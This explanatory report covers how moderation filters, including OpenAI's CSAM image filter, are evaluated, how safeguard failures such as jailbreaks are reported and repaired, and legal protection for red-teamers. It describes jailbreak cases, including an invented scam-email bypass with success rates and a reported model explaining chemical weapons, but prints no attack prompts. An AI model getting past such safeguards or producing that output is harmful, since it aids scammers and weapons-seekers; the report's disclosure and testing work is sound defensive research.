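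Some of the errors came from the threshold and others from the scores themselves. A measure called AUC helps separate the two. It is the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen hateful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold, and 50% is no better than guessing. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 61.6%. Its AUC was 82.9%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because AUC is usually higher than accuracy even at the best threshold. But if the scores of hateful and harmless sentences followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 82.9% would allow an accuracy of about 75%. A threshold that was too high therefore probably caused much of Perspective's error on this dataset. Google's service had an AUC of only 52.2% on HateXplain, so no change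 of threshold could have made it work well there.

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, but the reported accuracy of 70.3% and false-alarm rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54% if the test set is balanced.

### Errors by group and language

The services' accuracy varied widely depending on which group the text was about. ToxiGen's test had 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 as toxic, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. Across services, moderation was generally most accurate for text about women and less accurate for text about disabled, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people. The services often missed hate against disabled people.

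These differences also depend on the dataset. For text about LGBTQIA+ people, OpenAI's service had an AUC of 95% on HateXplain but only 72% on Civil Comments. A deployer that saw only one of these results would misjudge how well the filter protects this group.

A gap between groups might also arise because one group's sentences were harder or because the original labels were wrong. To deal with this, the researchers wrote 34 neutral pairs of sentences in which only the group's name changed, and compared the scores. They also estimated how much each word contributed to a score. They concluded that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate. This reliance helps explain why the services flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or reclaiming a slur, and why they missed hateful remarks that named no group.

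Filters can also block a model's harmless answers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which Mahomed and others had a GPT model write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television programmes. OpenAI's moderation flagged a substantial portion of them, and it flagged some genres more than others.

The four datasets are in English. According to Hartmann and colleagues, studies often find that moderation works worse in other languages, including Hindi and Arabic. One reason, according to Ramnauth and colleagues, is that these filters learn a fixed set of categories from a limited number of labelled examples. Filters can flag harmless text or miss harmful text. Open filters, for instance, tend to flag too much German, while a filter trained on little text in a language may miss its slurs.

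*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* and *Safety-Flag* found that open filters also miss many harmful items. Those tests covered more than hate speech, so they do not show how open filters compare with the commercial services.

The audit is also getting old. Its main results barely changed when the researchers checked them again in the summer of 2024, but the companies can replace a hosted model at any time. The audit is still good evidence of the kinds of mistakes to look for, but weaker evidence about which service to buy today.

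### How a maker's own test can flatter its filter

A maker can publish accurate test results that still make its filter look better than it is, most often because the test data resembles the training data. In one well-known hate speech dataset, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A filter trained on part of that dataset could do well on the rest by learning to recognise one person's style, and then fail on tweets by other people.

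A filter also scores better on its maker's own test because both usually follow the same rules about what is harmful. A deployer has its own rules, so it faces a mismatch with the filter's categories. Hartmann and colleagues had the same problem when they tested all five services on the same data. They had to work out which of each company's categories matched the dataset and then take the highest relevant score.

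A filter's maker can make its results look better by using a balanced test set, which raises precision, as the base-rate example showed. The maker can also pick the threshold after seeing the results, or compare its filter only with weak rivals. Outside testers make some of these choices too, but they have less reason to favour one product.

### Building a fair local test

The best remedy is for a deployer to test the filter on its own traffic, starting with a written definition of what counts as a violation. At least two people should then label each item without seeing the filter's score and record where they disagree, because an error on an item that divides careful reviewers is different from a plain mistake by the filter. Hartmann and colleagues cite the researchers Yin and Zubiaga, who similarly ask for data that the filter has not seen in training, detailed error analysis, and methods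 that allow for different interpretations of hate speech.

When harm is rare, the deployer needs two samples. A random sample of 10,000 images from the earlier example would contain about one abusive image, which is too few to measure recall, but it would give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, the filter would flag about 10 of the innocent images. A count of 10 is statistically compatible with an expected count of anywhere from about 5 to 18, or roughly 500 to 1,800 false alarms per million images. That is a wide range for somebody planning how many reviewers to hire.

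To measure recall, the deployer needs a second sample with many harmful items, such as past violations that users reported. The sample should exclude items found only because the filter under test flagged them, since the filter catches those by definition. If the filter catches 90 out of 100 harmful items, its true recall is probably between 83% and 94%. If the deployer has only 20 examples in one language and the filter catches 18, the range is 70% to 97%. A filter can therefore score well overall while its recall for a small group of users remains almost unknown. Even a large sample tends to overstate recall, because it leaves out the violations that nobody noticed.

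The deployer should choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise, it may pick a threshold that did well only by luck. Another easy check is to compare the filter's results on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name. Running the filter on live traffic for a week or two, without blocking anything, also helps show how many flags reviewers would face. The deployer should repeat all of these steps when the filter or the product changes.

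Filters for child sexual abuse material are the hardest to test, because most organisations cannot legally collect the material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law prevents the company from testing its own models even with simulated material. A deployer can still calculate a filter's precision from its reviewers' decisions, but it has almost no way to measure recall. It therefore depends on what the filter's maker publishes, which until November 2026 was very little.

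### OpenAI's filter for child sexual abuse images

In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 an image filter that detects possible CSAM, including new images that match no known fingerprint. The filter also separately signals whether the material may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI calls it the first broadly available filter with such a signal.

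It is free, but organisations must apply and get OpenAI's approval. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). This condition follows from the arithmetic above, since an organisation that acted on flags without reviewing them would probably accuse many innocent people.

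OpenAI's general Moderation API has a category for sexual content involving minors, but OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says that this category covers only text and that the API is not a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

NCMEC helped to design, train and evaluate the filter. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partnership gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. Few other organisations could have supplied this data, and it should be closer to real abuse than anything a company could legally assemble by itself. Any gaps in those cases also carry over to the filter.

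### Why 48% fewer flags means about twice the precision

OpenAI compared the new filter with its existing tool on user-uploaded images, which came from ChatGPT according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the new filter would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to be abusive.

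The last claim follows from the other two. If the old tool flagged N images and T of them were abusive, its precision was T/N. The new filter flags 0.52N images and still finds T abusive ones, so its precision is T/(0.52N), or 1.92 times as high. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new filter flags 520 and finds the same 100. Precision rises from 10% to 19%, and false alarms fall from 900 to 420.

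The figures also imply that at most about 52% of the old tool's flags were correct, because all T abusive images were among the new filter's 0.52N flags. The true share may have been far lower. Newsroom America's account does not identify the old tool, although in September 2025 OpenAI was using a classifier from the child-protection charity Thorn to look for new CSAM in uploads.

With the new filter, reviewers would see about half as many images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. An organisation could instead lower the threshold until reviewers had as many images as before, and would probably find more abuse. But the comparison gives little information about recall, because it doesn't count abusive images that both tools missed. "Roughly the same number" could also mean slightly fewer. If the new filter found 5% fewer abusive images, its precision would still be 1.83 times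 as high. A service with different users and a different base rate should expect different numbers.

### What the early partners measured

Three companies tried the filter before its release: fal, which hosts models that generate images and video; invideo AI, which makes video-editing software; and SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools. Their results, as reported by Newsroom America, measure different things, so they can't be compared on one scale.

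| Company | Result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision above a high threshold | How much abuse received lower scores |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a penalty | How many of the other flags were correct |
| SafetyKit | The filter detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of material | How many innocent drawings it flagged |

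fal's result is the most useful for planning. About seven in ten of the images at the top of its reviewers' queue were new CSAM, far above the 8% in the worked example. Some of the other 28% may still have been harmful, for instance because they were known material or fell just outside the legal definition. But the figure applies only to high-confidence flags, and precision would be lower for the rest.

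The 25% figure from invideo AI depends on the company's rules as well as the filter, so it is not the filter's precision. A company may decide not to ban someone whose image was borderline, or may lack enough evidence about who uploaded it. It may also ban people for something else that a reviewer noticed while checking the flag.

SafetyKit's result matters because one might expect filters trained on photographs to do badly on drawings. A recall of 90% is high, but a filter could reach it by flagging most cartoons that show children, so the figure is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate.

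### Detection by race and age

Along with the filter, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes how a model works and how well it performs. The most troubling result in it is a racial disparity. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the filter's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups in the test.

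An overall average can easily hide a gap this large. If, say, 10% of abusive images showed Black children and the filter caught 87% of the others, total recall would be about 84%, and a buyer who saw only that number would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that the test set must be realistic. The tags follow US racial categories, which poorly describe how a child looks in a picture, and filters trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, may behave differently. The gap still matters. Earlier research has found similar disparities in text moderation and image filtering, so the most likely explanation is a real weakness that competing products may share. The makers of those products publish no comparable figures, and outsiders cannot check whether they do share it.

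A deployer can do only a little about the gap. Lowering the threshold for all images should find more abuse of Black children, but it would also cause more false alarms for everyone. Setting a lower threshold for one group would require another system to guess the race of each person in an image, which would introduce errors and privacy problems. It would be better for OpenAI to find the cause and retrain the filter. According to ROOST's account of the model card, the filter also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

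### How Coop connects detection, review and reporting

A score is of little use to a company that has nobody to review the image and no procedure for reporting it. ROOST's Coop is free software for reviewing and reporting images, which an organisation runs on its own machines.

An uploaded image can go through several detectors. Hash matching detects copies of known material. For images that nobody has identified before, Coop can use Google's Content Safety API and, since November 2026, OpenAI's filter. The organisation sets rules for handling flagged images, and Coop queues them for a trained reviewer. The reviewer decides what each image is, and Coop records the decision. If an image is CSAM, the reviewer can report it to NCMEC from the same system. Coop also handles appeals, which matter because some users will lose accounts over false alarms.

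ROOST says Coop is the only free tool that offers both review and reporting, the two things an applicant needs for access to OpenAI's filter. A small company can therefore qualify without buying software. Using Coop also makes it easier to change detectors, because a new one plugs into the same queue and reviewers don't have to learn another system. This partly addresses the concern about depending on a single vendor.

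The company would still have to pay reviewers, however. At the error rates from the earlier example, a small service with 50,000 images a month would receive about five abusive images, catch four or five of them, and wrongly flag about 50 others. One trained person could review the flagged images in under an hour, but the company would also need a substitute for holidays and support for both people. Coop runs on the company's own machines, but OpenAI provides the filter through its API, so the company would have to send users' images to OpenAI.

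### Why the model card matters

Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find new CSAM. Without published error rates, a safety team had to choose its threshold and hire reviewers largely by guesswork. The model card gives such a team a starting point by reporting how precision and recall trade off, with separate results for photographs and AI-generated images. It also notes that precision can be very different on live traffic than on OpenAI's test set, for the reasons in the base-rate example.

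ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM filter, and people at ROOST and elsewhere had campaigned for one. They describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which the difficulty of evaluating these filters and the legal constraints around the material discourage anyone from publishing first. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies also fear criticism or even legal liability. A company that publishes a model card has to be willing to disclose figures like the 61.3%. Coop puts a little pressure on other companies by displaying a model card for every outside detector and leaving the fields blank where the maker has provided nothing.

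Some of the praise comes from interested parties. OpenAI is a founding partner of ROOST and launched the filter with Coop, and Camille François of ROOST co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues. The article's argument does not depend on trusting OpenAI, though. A company that wanted only to advertise its filter would be unlikely to have published the result for Black children, and that result is useful to deployers whatever OpenAI's motives were.

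The card reports a company's test of its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without access to the same restricted images. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks of CSAM detection, which no single company can provide. ROOST is trying to start on this with research into the accuracy of these tools, led by the scientist Rebecca Portnoff. For an independent test, an organisation that may lawfully hold the images, such as NCMEC, would need to run each company's filter on the same set and publish the misses and false alarms by age, race and type of image.

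## Receiving reports of failed safeguards and coordinating the repair

Tests before release never catch every safeguard failure, and outsiders will find some of the rest. A developer then has to check their reports, repair the failures and agree with them on what to publish. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated this work for ordinary software since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking until nothing is left to do: "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?"

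### How CERT/CC and Project Zero handle a report

CERT/CC acts as a go-between for researchers and vendors, the companies whose products have the flaws. Its staff check whether each report is accurate and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept a case, they contact the vendor and set an embargo, typically 45 days from the first attempt at contact. During the embargo, they help the vendor develop and test a fix, and they warn downstream vendors, whose own products contain the flawed software. The vendor and the researcher usually see a draft of the public notice, which explains the flaw and how to get the fix, one or two weeks before publication.

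Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor can't prevent publication by ignoring the report, because the deadline applies whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. CERT/CC argues that without responsible disclosure, researchers often feel they have to publish on their own to force a vendor to act. Researchers who report through CERT/CC remain free to publish whenever they like.

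Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it (Google Project Zero, 2019). A vendor that is nearly ready can get 14 more days, but the deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Willis (2025) announced that the team now also names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but keeps the technical details private. The team hopes this will help downstream companies prepare for the fix.

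CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree about whom to tell during the embargo. CERT/CC informs trusted parties who can help with a solution, often including vendors whose products are unaffected and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero normally shares a report only with the vendor because, in its experience, wider sharing has made leaks more likely and delayed fixes. Microsoft faces the same risk when it gives security firms early notice. The disagreement matters more for AI because models from different developers often share a weakness.

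### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Vendors did much better once Project Zero set deadlines. By July 2025, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws (4.5%) without an available fix. Schoen (2022) reports that the average repair time also fell, from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, and that only one flaw in 2021 overran both the deadline and the grace period. SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched on Average* gives the figures in between, 67 days in 2019 and 54 in 2020.

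Google Project Zero also keeps a public list of its recent reports. By 3 November 2026, vendors had closed 57 of the reports listed for the year in an average of about 48 days, with 54 closed within 90 days. The average excludes reports that are still open, so it somewhat overstates how fast vendors are. Six reports were overdue, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

These figures have no control group, and vendors might have become faster anyway. Project Zero also says that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. Its best evidence is that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years of reports about the same product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study of software vendors by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang as evidence that disclosure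 greatly speeds up the release of fixes. Deadlines probably speed up software repairs, but nobody can make the same comparison for AI safeguards yet because developers don't publish how long their repairs take.

### What is different about a safeguard failure

A software bug usually causes the same error each time the program receives the same input. A generative model generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. A single screenshot shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

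The randomness also makes a repair harder to check. Suppose a technique for getting past a safeguard works 20% of the time. After a repair, a tester tries it ten times and the model refuses every time. If the repair had changed nothing, the chance of ten refusals would still be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The tester needs 14 refusals in a row to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the technique works only 1% of the time. A failure that rare still matters, because an attacker can automate the attempts.

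An outsider who can't reproduce a failure may be testing a different version of the model. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of a hosted service often can't see which version they have, so they can't tell whether the failure was fixed or just didn't recur by chance.

Failures often carry over from one developer's model to another's. Someone who finds such a failure may want to report it to a dozen organisations, and filling in the forms can take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). If the researcher tells only one developer, the others may stay exposed.

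Developers can also make a failure much rarer without removing it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a model learns from examples when to answer and when to refuse, and no model learns this perfectly. Good defences still make a large difference. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found some narrower failures but no universal one. But in April, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal failure in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours.

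A stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests, so a developer and a researcher need to agree on what counts as a repair. They might require, for instance, that the attack succeed less than 1% of the time, with little increase in false alarms.

Project Zero waits an extra 30 days before publishing the details of a flaw so that users can install the fix. A hosted model doesn't need this delay, because its users have nothing to install. For a model with open weights, no delay is long enough, because old copies stay in use. The published account may therefore have to leave out the exact method of bypassing the safeguard permanently.

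### What a good report contains

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations about what a report on an AI system should include. People who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted more detail. The table lists the most useful details to include when reporting a safeguard failure.

| Detail | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and mode, and whether the tester used the website, the API or another company's product | Different safeguards may have been running |
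| Time of the test and a session identifier | Staff can find the exchange in their logs |
| Steps to reproduce the failure | Staff can run the same test themselves |
| Number of attempts, number of successes and range of requests | Staff can judge how serious the failure is and check the repair |
| What the model should have done, and which policy it broke | The reporter and the developer may disagree about whether it failed |
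| Other models affected, and who already knows | The other developers may need a warning |
| Plans to publish | A failure that is about to become public is more urgent |

Existing forms often omit these details. Most have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The people who receive reports said plans to publish were critical for deciding what to handle first, yet only CERT/CC's form and one of Google's included a question about publication.

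Reports about child sexual abuse material need separate handling because possessing the evidence may itself be illegal. Child-safety experts recommended that reporters send the evidence only to an appropriate authority, such as NCMEC in the United States. The developer would get a separate report that identifies the model and the type of failure but includes none of the abuse material.

### Which companies accept reports

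Piao and colleagues also sorted the 264 AI companies in their 2025 survey by attitude to reports about AI.

| Attitude | Companies | Share given in the paper | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 16% | The company says which AI problems it will or won't accept, or where to send them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | The company accepts reports of flaws but its policy doesn't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | The company has no reporting channel or refuses reports about AI |

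(The first share should be 17%, since 46 is 17.4% of 264.) Only seven of the 103 "restrictive" companies refused reports about AI outright, so the label sounds too hostile. For the other 96, the researchers couldn't find a way to report anything. "Proactive" is also a generous label, since only nine of those 46 companies gave researchers real encouragement and guidance. Another 29 only added AI to their existing lists, and eight sent AI reports to a separate address that offered no reward.

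Companies were most willing to accept reports of threats to their own property and their customers' data. Nine of the ten policies that took a position on model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) accepted reports of it. Only three of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and 10 of 22 accepted reports of harmful or insecure outputs. Companies that excluded AI problems often said that the behaviour was expected, had no clear effect on security or could not be reproduced reliably.

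Some companies have opened reporting channels since the survey ended in August 2025. A year later, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed the safety address of Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, to report a universal failure of its model's safeguards. He included evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, but got only an automated reply.

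### FLARE-AI and its audit of reporting systems

Researchers who do find a channel face another problem, because each one works differently. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine offered a way to make a report public, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. Longpre's team found little evidence that developers shared reports with their competitors.

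FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool that lets a researcher write one report for everyone. It follows *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by some of the researchers who built the tool, in accepting any kind of flaw, including safety problems that security programmes would reject. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves CSAM. If it does involve CSAM, the tool stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can fill in up to 30.

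FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models named in it. The reporter chooses whom to send it to, or can download it without sending it to anyone. The tool doesn't keep reports centrally by default, which makes it less attractive to attackers. The design also lets public databases receive less technical detail than developers do.

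In July 2026, when Zhu and colleagues released the tool as a demonstration, only a few organisations were receiving reports through it. Anthropic, Google and others had helped to design it, but that didn't commit them to act on reports, and the tool can't make any developer respond. Security researchers had tried early versions with real flaws they had found, and their comments led to improvements. The tool should save researchers a lot of paperwork, but nobody has yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs.

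### Non-disclosure terms and Google's objection

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay researchers to report safeguard failures involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the developer's judgement of how serious the failure is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements never expire. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing failures outside the programme without its consent, even after they are repaired, and OpenAI's terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and communication. The terms also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

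Some secrecy is necessary, because a prompt that produces weapons instructions could remain dangerous for years. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Under their August 2026 proposal, confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. A general description might still help a skilled attacker, so the details would need care. A permanent ban on disclosing that a failure existed is much harder to justify, because it mainly protects the developer's reputation.

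They also want developers to publish the criteria they use to grade reports and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Developers currently grade their own failures and have a reason to rate them as less serious. Bounties should stay open all year and cover many kinds of serious harm. Some have run for only a month or two and covered one narrow subject.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme partly because it expects repairs to be slow, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Piao and colleagues record two further reasons, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Google instead relies on feedback buttons in its products for reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and could mark an answer as unsafe, but they had nowhere to explain the method that produced it and got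 no acknowledgement.

Google's reasons justify a longer deadline for difficult repairs, but not refusing reports. The point about a user's own session is fair if the only result is a rude answer, but not if the answer helps the user attack somebody else. Refusing reports also gives researchers less reason to stay quiet. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details. If jailbreak researchers followed the same rule, they would publish dangerous methods at once.

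### Anthropic's open channel and the cyber severity scale

A dispute in June 2026 showed why developers and governments need a common way to grade failures. Within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past its cybersecurity safeguards. CNAS recounts that the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew public access entirely. Anthropic described the failure as potentially narrow and said the evidence was only verbal, while the government said the report came from a highly credible partner.

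As the restrictions ended, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale. The draft that Anthropic published has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
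- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If the first score is zero, the failure is at level 0 whatever the others are. Anthropic's example is the log4j flaw. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, because in this example no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A developer can raise the final level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it.

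The last of the four scores, which measures how easily attackers could obtain a method, is zero if the method took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. A developer that repaired the highest levels first might therefore act on a published report before a confidential one, which would reward researchers for going public. The power to raise the level could prevent this, but a fixed deadline for every accepted report would be a better safeguard.

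CNAS proposed a similar scale that also covers whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's task. It wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive reports, reproduce the failures and grade them. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could still grade its own model. The rule against lowering a level is of limited use if the developer chose the original scores.

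Anthropic also opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but researchers are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber than about biology because of government pressure, and they want the same terms for both. A better reason for some of the difference may be that defenders can patch the software a cyberattack targets but have no such fix for a published weapon recipe. That is a reason to keep the recipe secret, though, which the proposed terms would already do.

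### Sharing reports between developers

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information privately with each other about serious risks. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. They can exchange details of jailbreaks and other weaknesses, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security.

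The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year but gives no figures or examples. Its secrecy may explain why Longpre and colleagues saw so little evidence of sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement, which it could do without revealing any methods. Even if members shared information often, the arrangement would leave out smaller developers, and a researcher could not tell whether a report had reached the other companies.

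For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check the identity of people who send reports, grade each failure by one public standard and warn all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward and release statistics on how long each model's repairs took, which AI currently lacks.

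A clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for many models, so a break-in could do more damage than a leak from one developer. The participating developers would fund the rewards, which raises the same questions about independence as their payments to evaluators. CNAS's proposal avoids relying on developers' money by giving the work to the government. But the Forum warns that companies share less when they fear it will expose them to penalties, and the Fable 5 episode gave them reason for that fear. An independent body with secure funding seems the better place to start, provided it can pass the most serious cases to the government.

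### Reports written by machines

Any open channel will also attract poor reports, and AI makes them easy to write. Piao and colleagues found that companies were already struggling with the number of reports irrelevant to security. The policies of two of the nine most supportive companies addressed researchers' use of automated tools or AI, for instance by requiring disclosure. Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI worried about near-duplicates, since the same jailbreak can be submitted in hundreds of slightly different wordings. They suggested using software to group reports by meaning.

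A developer that received 1,000 reports a month and spent half an hour on each would need about three full-time staff just to read them. But an AI developer can automate more of the checking than most software companies. If a report includes exact steps and a claimed success rate, the developer can run the steps 200 times overnight and set the report aside if it fails the test. A specialist then only has to judge whether the model's answers in the remaining cases are dangerous. This approach also lets the developer consider good machine-written reports, which a ban on AI assistance would exclude.

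The developer should still read some of the reports that fail screening, because a short message from an ordinary user may describe a real failure without enough detail to reproduce it.

### A hypothetical report from receipt to publication

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027 a university researcher reports a technique that makes a hosted chatbot write scam emails. She has tried it 200 times with 20 different requests, and it worked 68 times, or 34%. It also worked 15% of the time on a second developer's hosted model and 50% of the time on a third developer's open-weight model. She sends the report to all three developers and to CERT/CC, which takes the case and contacts the developers the same day. The normal 45-day embargo will end on 25 February. (The case is invented, but the timetable follows CERT/CC's practice.)

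On 13 January the first developer confirms it has received the report. Its staff repeat the test and succeed 61 times out of 200, close enough to her result that chance could explain the difference. They tell her they grade the failure as moderate because the bypass works for many requests but gives scammers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

The developer installs a retrained filter on 29 January. The original wording now works only 3% of the time, but the researcher's rewritten versions work 11% of the time, because the filter has learned her wording better than her technique. A second attempt, on 12 February, lets through only two of 400 new versions, so the true rate is probably below 2%. The filter now blocks 0.7% of harmless requests, up from 0.5%, which the developer decides is acceptable.

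The second developer started later and asks for two more weeks. Nobody seems to be using the technique yet, so CERT/CC and the researcher agree to move publication to 11 March. The third developer publishes new weights on 24 February.

CERT/CC circulates a draft notice on 1 March. The first developer asks the researcher to leave out the original 34% success rate. She refuses, because deployers need to know how exposed they were, but she agrees to withhold the prompts because they still work on old copies of the open-weight model. On 11 March CERT/CC publishes the notice with her name on it. It lists the affected models, the date of each repair and the success rates before and after, and it advises anyone still running the old weights to replace them or add a filter.

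## Giving outside testers legal protection

The researcher in that example asked a hosted chatbot for scam emails 200 times. Developers' usage policies generally forbid such requests whatever their purpose, so the developer could have closed her account instead of fixing the failure. A safe harbour would remove that risk for people who test in good faith.

### What a tester risks

The most immediate risk to outside testers is an account ban. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A banned researcher also loses access for other projects, because the leading hosted models require an account.

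A developer can also sue testers. Its terms of service usually require users to follow its usage policy, so a forbidden request may be a breach of contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) cites two American laws that could also expose testers to liability. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, and a court might decide that a tester who got past a safeguard had no authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works.

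These risks can change what researchers study. Longpre's group concluded from informal discussions with colleagues that some researchers choose milder subjects, test text when images would be more revealing, or share findings only with close contacts. Such discussions are weak evidence of how much testing the risks prevent. The group cited account bans in generative AI research, but its examples of lawsuits and legal threats came from social media research and computer security.

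Klyman and colleagues argue that the terms may deter thousands of researchers, even though many papers on jailbreaks are published. They say that much of this work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies, and that less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. If they are right, the number of published papers does not show how many people the terms deter.

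### The two parts of the 2024 proposal

Longpre's group asked developers to make two voluntary promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not take legal action over good-faith research that follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for testing and reporting. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would not suspend or restrict a researcher's account for such research.

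A researcher needs both a promise not to sue and an account that stays open, because an automated system can lock them out despite the promise, and keeping the account doesn't prevent a later lawsuit.

The technical part is harder to deliver, because a good-faith tester and a criminal can send identical requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. A developer could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts, so that it can't favour people it likes. Or it could keep its normal enforcement and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first approach prevents interruptions but requires someone to vet researchers in advance. The second is open to anyone, though a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

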